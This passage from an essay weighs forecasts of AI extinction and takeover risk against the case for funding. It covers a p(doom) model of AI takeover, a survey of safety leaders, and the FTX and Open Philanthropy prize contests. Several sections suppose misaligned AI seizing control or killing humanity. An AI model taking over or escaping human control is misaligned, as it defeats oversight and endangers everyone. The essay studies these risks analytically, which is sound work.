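| Yearly chance of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Value of the long-run future above which faster science is a bad bet | About 19,000 years of today's global welfare | About 95 years |

Science would still be worthwhile unless deaths short of extinction added more than about 0.13% to everyone's yearly risk of death, which is over three times the experts' estimate. The risk of extinction can change that conclusion, because the experts' estimate of it is 143 times the superforecasters'. The values in the bottom row differ by even more, a factor of about 200, mostly because the experts' higher estimate of deaths also lowers the benefits of science.

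The long-run future here means everything after a change, such as transformative AI, so large that past trends no longer help predict what happens. Its value depends on how much weight a funder gives to distant generations. The American government's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis uses a discount rate of 1.1% a year for the longest periods. With Clancy's assumptions about growth, that rate makes the long-run future worth about 130 years of today's welfare. A funder who used that rate should slow science down if she trusted the experts and speed it up if she trusted the superforecasters.

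Clancy prefers the superforecasters for three reasons:

- **Understanding of other people's views.** XPT participants also predicted each other's forecasts. Among superforecasters, the fifth who did this best put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, and the fifth who did it worst put it at 7%. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%.
- **General pessimism.** The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid impact would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least worried third gave 0.01%. Clancy suspects that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe, and that they get less feedback on their mistakes than superforecasters do.
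- **Track records.** In a 2014 report, biosecurity experts and futurists estimated how likely various groups were to attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks and their lowest to 1.23. There was apparently one.

None of these is strong evidence. Knowing what other people think may show that a forecaster has conventional opinions rather than correct ones. The correlation between fear of AI and fear of asteroids suggests that temperament affects forecasts, but superforecasters could be the ones who are wrong, since tournaments rarely test forecasts of events this unlikely. Even if 2.75 attacks had been the correct expectation, there would have been about a 24% chance of one or none. Clancy himself calls the evidence on track records scant.

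He puts the chance that the superforecasters are right at about three in four. If the experts are right instead, he sees an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already happened, in which case slowing science wouldn't help. He also sees an even chance that faster science would reduce the danger by producing defences sooner. That leaves a probability of about 6% that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction:

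0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

But an unlikely case can still dominate the decision if it is bad enough. If faster science is treated as neutral for extinction where it comes too late to matter or brings defences sooner, averaging the yearly extinction risk over Clancy's own odds gives about 0.0015%, ten times the superforecasters' figure. That lowers the break-even value of the future from 19,000 years to roughly 2,000. Clancy recognises that the 6% could outweigh everything else, but he does not decide on that basis because he distrusts models so far from historical experience.

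He advises treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals, each with its own policies, as a government does when it cuts taxes to encourage growth and subsidises clean energy. Separating the goals is harder with AI, because the systems that would bring the benefits are the same ones that might take over.

### How much risk would be worth taking for faster growth

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, apply cost-benefit reasoning to AI takeover. They imagine a benevolent social planner who decides for all of humanity, and calculate the greatest risk of extinction she would accept in return for much faster economic growth.

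They divide the risk into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals are misaligned from the start (p₃), and that an AI with good goals at first can't correct them later (p₄). Then:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the total risk is about 19%. If transformative AI is certain, takeover and misalignment each have a 30% chance, and p₄ is 50%, the total is about 20%. These two sets of estimates give almost the same total but call for different priorities. A policy that cut the chance of takeover by 10 percentage points would reduce the total risk by 3.75 percentage points under the first set and 6.5 under the second.

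In the main calculation, the planner compares two futures. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk of extinction. With one, a misaligned AI kills everyone immediately, or a well-aligned AI raises growth to 30% a year. If total welfare is W₀ without a takeover and W₁ with a well-aligned AI in charge, the most risk she would accept is:

1 − W₀/W₁

Their main assumption is about how quickly extra consumption loses its value. They measure welfare from consumption C as:

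u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

When θ is 1, this becomes the logarithm of C, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. When θ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, and no amount of growth can push it higher. With a discount rate of 3%, the results are:

| θ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
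| 1.5 (baseline) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The baseline answer is lower than even the XPT superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and that estimate isn't conditional on a takeover. Growiec and Prettner chose 1.5 because most studies of individuals find values above 1. They admit that people's attitudes to risks with their own consumption may be a poor guide to their attitudes to risks for the whole species. They also warn that the real decision will probably be made by a few political leaders or company heads, who may be unusually willing to gamble.

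The 0.28% depends just as much on how well off the model assumes people already are. In the model, welfare is zero, the same as being dead, when consumption equals 1, which is meant to represent bare subsistence. The published results fit the formula only if consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. At θ = 1.5, people would then already have 99.5% of the highest possible welfare, so growth could add very little. If consumption today were 50 times subsistence, the planner would accept a risk of about 9%. Her decision would then depend on whose forecast she believed, whereas with a limit of 0.28% she would refuse under almost any forecast.

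The model also leaves out an important option, very fast growth under human control, because it assumes that slow human decisions would hold the economy back unless AI took over. Its main calculation doesn't count lives saved by AI medicine. Counting them would make the gamble more attractive.

Growiec and Prettner then ask what the planner would pay to avoid the danger if nobody could stop AI development. Even with θ at 1, she would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that humanity spends far too little on AI safety. But this figure assumes a world economy growing at 30% a year and complete removal of the risk, which no research programme can guarantee. The model also doesn't estimate how much an extra billion dollars spent today would reduce the risk. The result is a good reason to look hard for effective safety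 work, but funders can't use it to judge whether a particular project is effective.

### Why people who fear takeover might not want more money spent on it

In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey and agreed to share their responses. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. They also rated whether various problems should get more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"):

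| Problem | Average rating |
|---|---|
| People using AI to take over, for example to create a permanent dictatorship | +0.78 |
| Making the long-term future better, beyond avoiding disaster | +0.51 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing human takeover. They leaned slightly toward fewer resources for work on misaligned AI, equivalent to about eight more people choosing "less" than "more".

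A high estimate of risk doesn't contradict that answer. The question was about changes from current spending, so someone could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still think human takeover gets too little attention. One respondent wrote that all the problems deserved much more support, so the answers focused on which were most neglected. "Permanent human disempowerment" may also have included dictatorships that use AI, so the 25% may not be an estimate of takeover by misaligned AI alone.

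Respondents whose median date for AGI was 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for addressing misaligned AI, and those with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer. Those with shorter timelines also tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. Urgency may matter more than the size of the risk, since someone who expects AGI in 2040 has more time to work on alignment later.

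One critic who knew the event well objected that the organisers had invited people who largely agreed with each other. Prominent members of the community had also argued for more work on human takeover in memos that attendees read beforehand. The organisers replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos appeared first, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, though they lacked full data on this. Another reader listed several groups with their own views on AI risk, including academic machine-learning researchers and supporters of a pause, and doubted that enough of their leading thinkers had attended.

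The critic also found the question about resources confusing. Some people may have imagined a growing budget and voted for more of everything, and others a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another. An average of −0.14 could easily come from a mixture of the two. Support for work on human takeover is large enough that some confusion would not eliminate it, but it is still the opinion of a selected group.

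Respondents could also choose up to three kinds of work that they thought deserved significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy were among the most popular choices. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. This is surprising for people so worried about AI, unless they think technical work already has plenty of support or that politics is now the main obstacle.

### A prize for changing a funder's mind

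In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made the link between probabilities and priorities unusually explicit. Nick Beckstead, who worked there, published the fund's current estimates and offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved one of them far enough:

| Claim | Estimate | Prize if it fell to | Prize if it rose to |
|---|---|---|---|
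| Loss of control of AI causes extinction or drastically limits humanity's potential, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

For the claims about loss of control and AGI by 2043, the prize rose to $1.5 million if the estimate fell below 3% or rose above 75%. The estimates were Beckstead's own and did not necessarily represent his colleagues' views. They imply a 3% to 9% chance of a catastrophe from AGI developed by 2070, since his probability of AGI by then must have been between 20% and 60%.

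Beckstead thought better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. He thought the fund's work on AI might be "a misguided sideshow", might deserve even more money, or might be focusing on the wrong part of the problem. He rewarded only large changes in probability because they would have clearer consequences for the fund's work. But he did not publish a budget for each probability, so outsiders couldn't tell how a fall from 15% to 7% would have changed spending.

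The fund also judged its own contest, which was awkward because it had to decide whether its past grants were a mistake. As a check, independent superforecasters could recommend a prize of $200,000 or more for an entry that the fund had rejected but they found persuasive.

FTX went bankrupt before the December deadline and the fund's staff resigned, so nobody learned whether a good argument would have changed how the fund spent its money. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, said the prizes would very probably go unpaid.

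Open Philanthropy (2023) then ran a smaller contest, which it called the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's. It offered $225,000 for six essays that could influence its views on AI timelines and risk. Schukraft (2023) reports 135 submissions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets are not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years and a critique of using human evolution to predict AI behaviour. Freitas-Groff's collection of base rates for catastrophe shared second prize.

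Some readers worried that these sceptical winners meant the funder was losing interest in AI risk just as the danger was growing. The contest's organiser replied that the essays had not changed the judges' views much, and that the winners were more sceptical than the judges because the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own outlook. Some judges put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 5% if AGI arrived by 2070, and others put it at about 50%, so the funder had no single probability from which to calculate a budget.

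Schukraft announced a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for the XPT, which he called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for evidence against its own position, though this doesn't show that the evidence changed its other funding.

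### What forecasting organisations choose to study

A view of the risk helps explain what some forecasting organisations study, but explains little about their methods. The AI Futures Project is the clearest case. Its members tend to give high estimates of the risk, such as the 70% chance of catastrophe that Growiec and Prettner list for Daniel Kokotajlo, and many of them expect very capable AI within years. They write detailed scenarios in which companies automate AI research and lose control of the resulting AI. People who put the risk at 0.1% would be unlikely to spend so much time on that sequence of events. But the project's members could have responded to the same worry by running surveys or testing models, so the worry doesn't explain why they chose to write scenarios.

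Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can still support METR's tests for dangerous capabilities, as long as they think it is likely enough to be worth checking for. The results are also useful to sceptics, because the best shared crux in the 2023 experiment depended on what METR or a similar group would find. Epoch AI's data on AI progress are also useful to both sides, and its director doubts that a violent takeover is likely.

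The Forecasting Research Institute describes its mission as "advancing the science of forecasting for the public good". Its founders argued in the launch announcement that all decisions rely on predictions, so more accurate predictions should lead to better decisions. That argument applies equally to pandemics or economic policy and requires no opinion about AI. The institute looks for cruxes because it wants to know why informed people disagree, and it would have the same reason if everyone's risk estimates were ten times lower.

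The Forecasting Research Institute also lets participants in its expert panel, LEAP, influence the survey questions. The institute told a reader that organisers had asked panelists to list AI's cognitive limitations, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next survey. The early surveys focused on AI progress, and the institute promised to add questions about risk later.

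Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a two-year grant of $1,071,000 to the institute for a panel of AI experts to forecast capabilities, adoption and economic effects. The grant came from Open Philanthropy's programme on potential risks from advanced AI. An organisation like the institute, which has no official position on takeover, can therefore study AI partly because its funder is worried about the risks.

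Metaculus depends even less on a shared view, because its users forecast many subjects in science, technology and geopolitics. Their estimate for extinction from AI is one result among many and doesn't explain the choice of questions. The site also covers earlier steps that are easier to score, such as the arrival of transformative AI. In April 2026, its median forecast for that was 2032, according to Growiec and Prettner.
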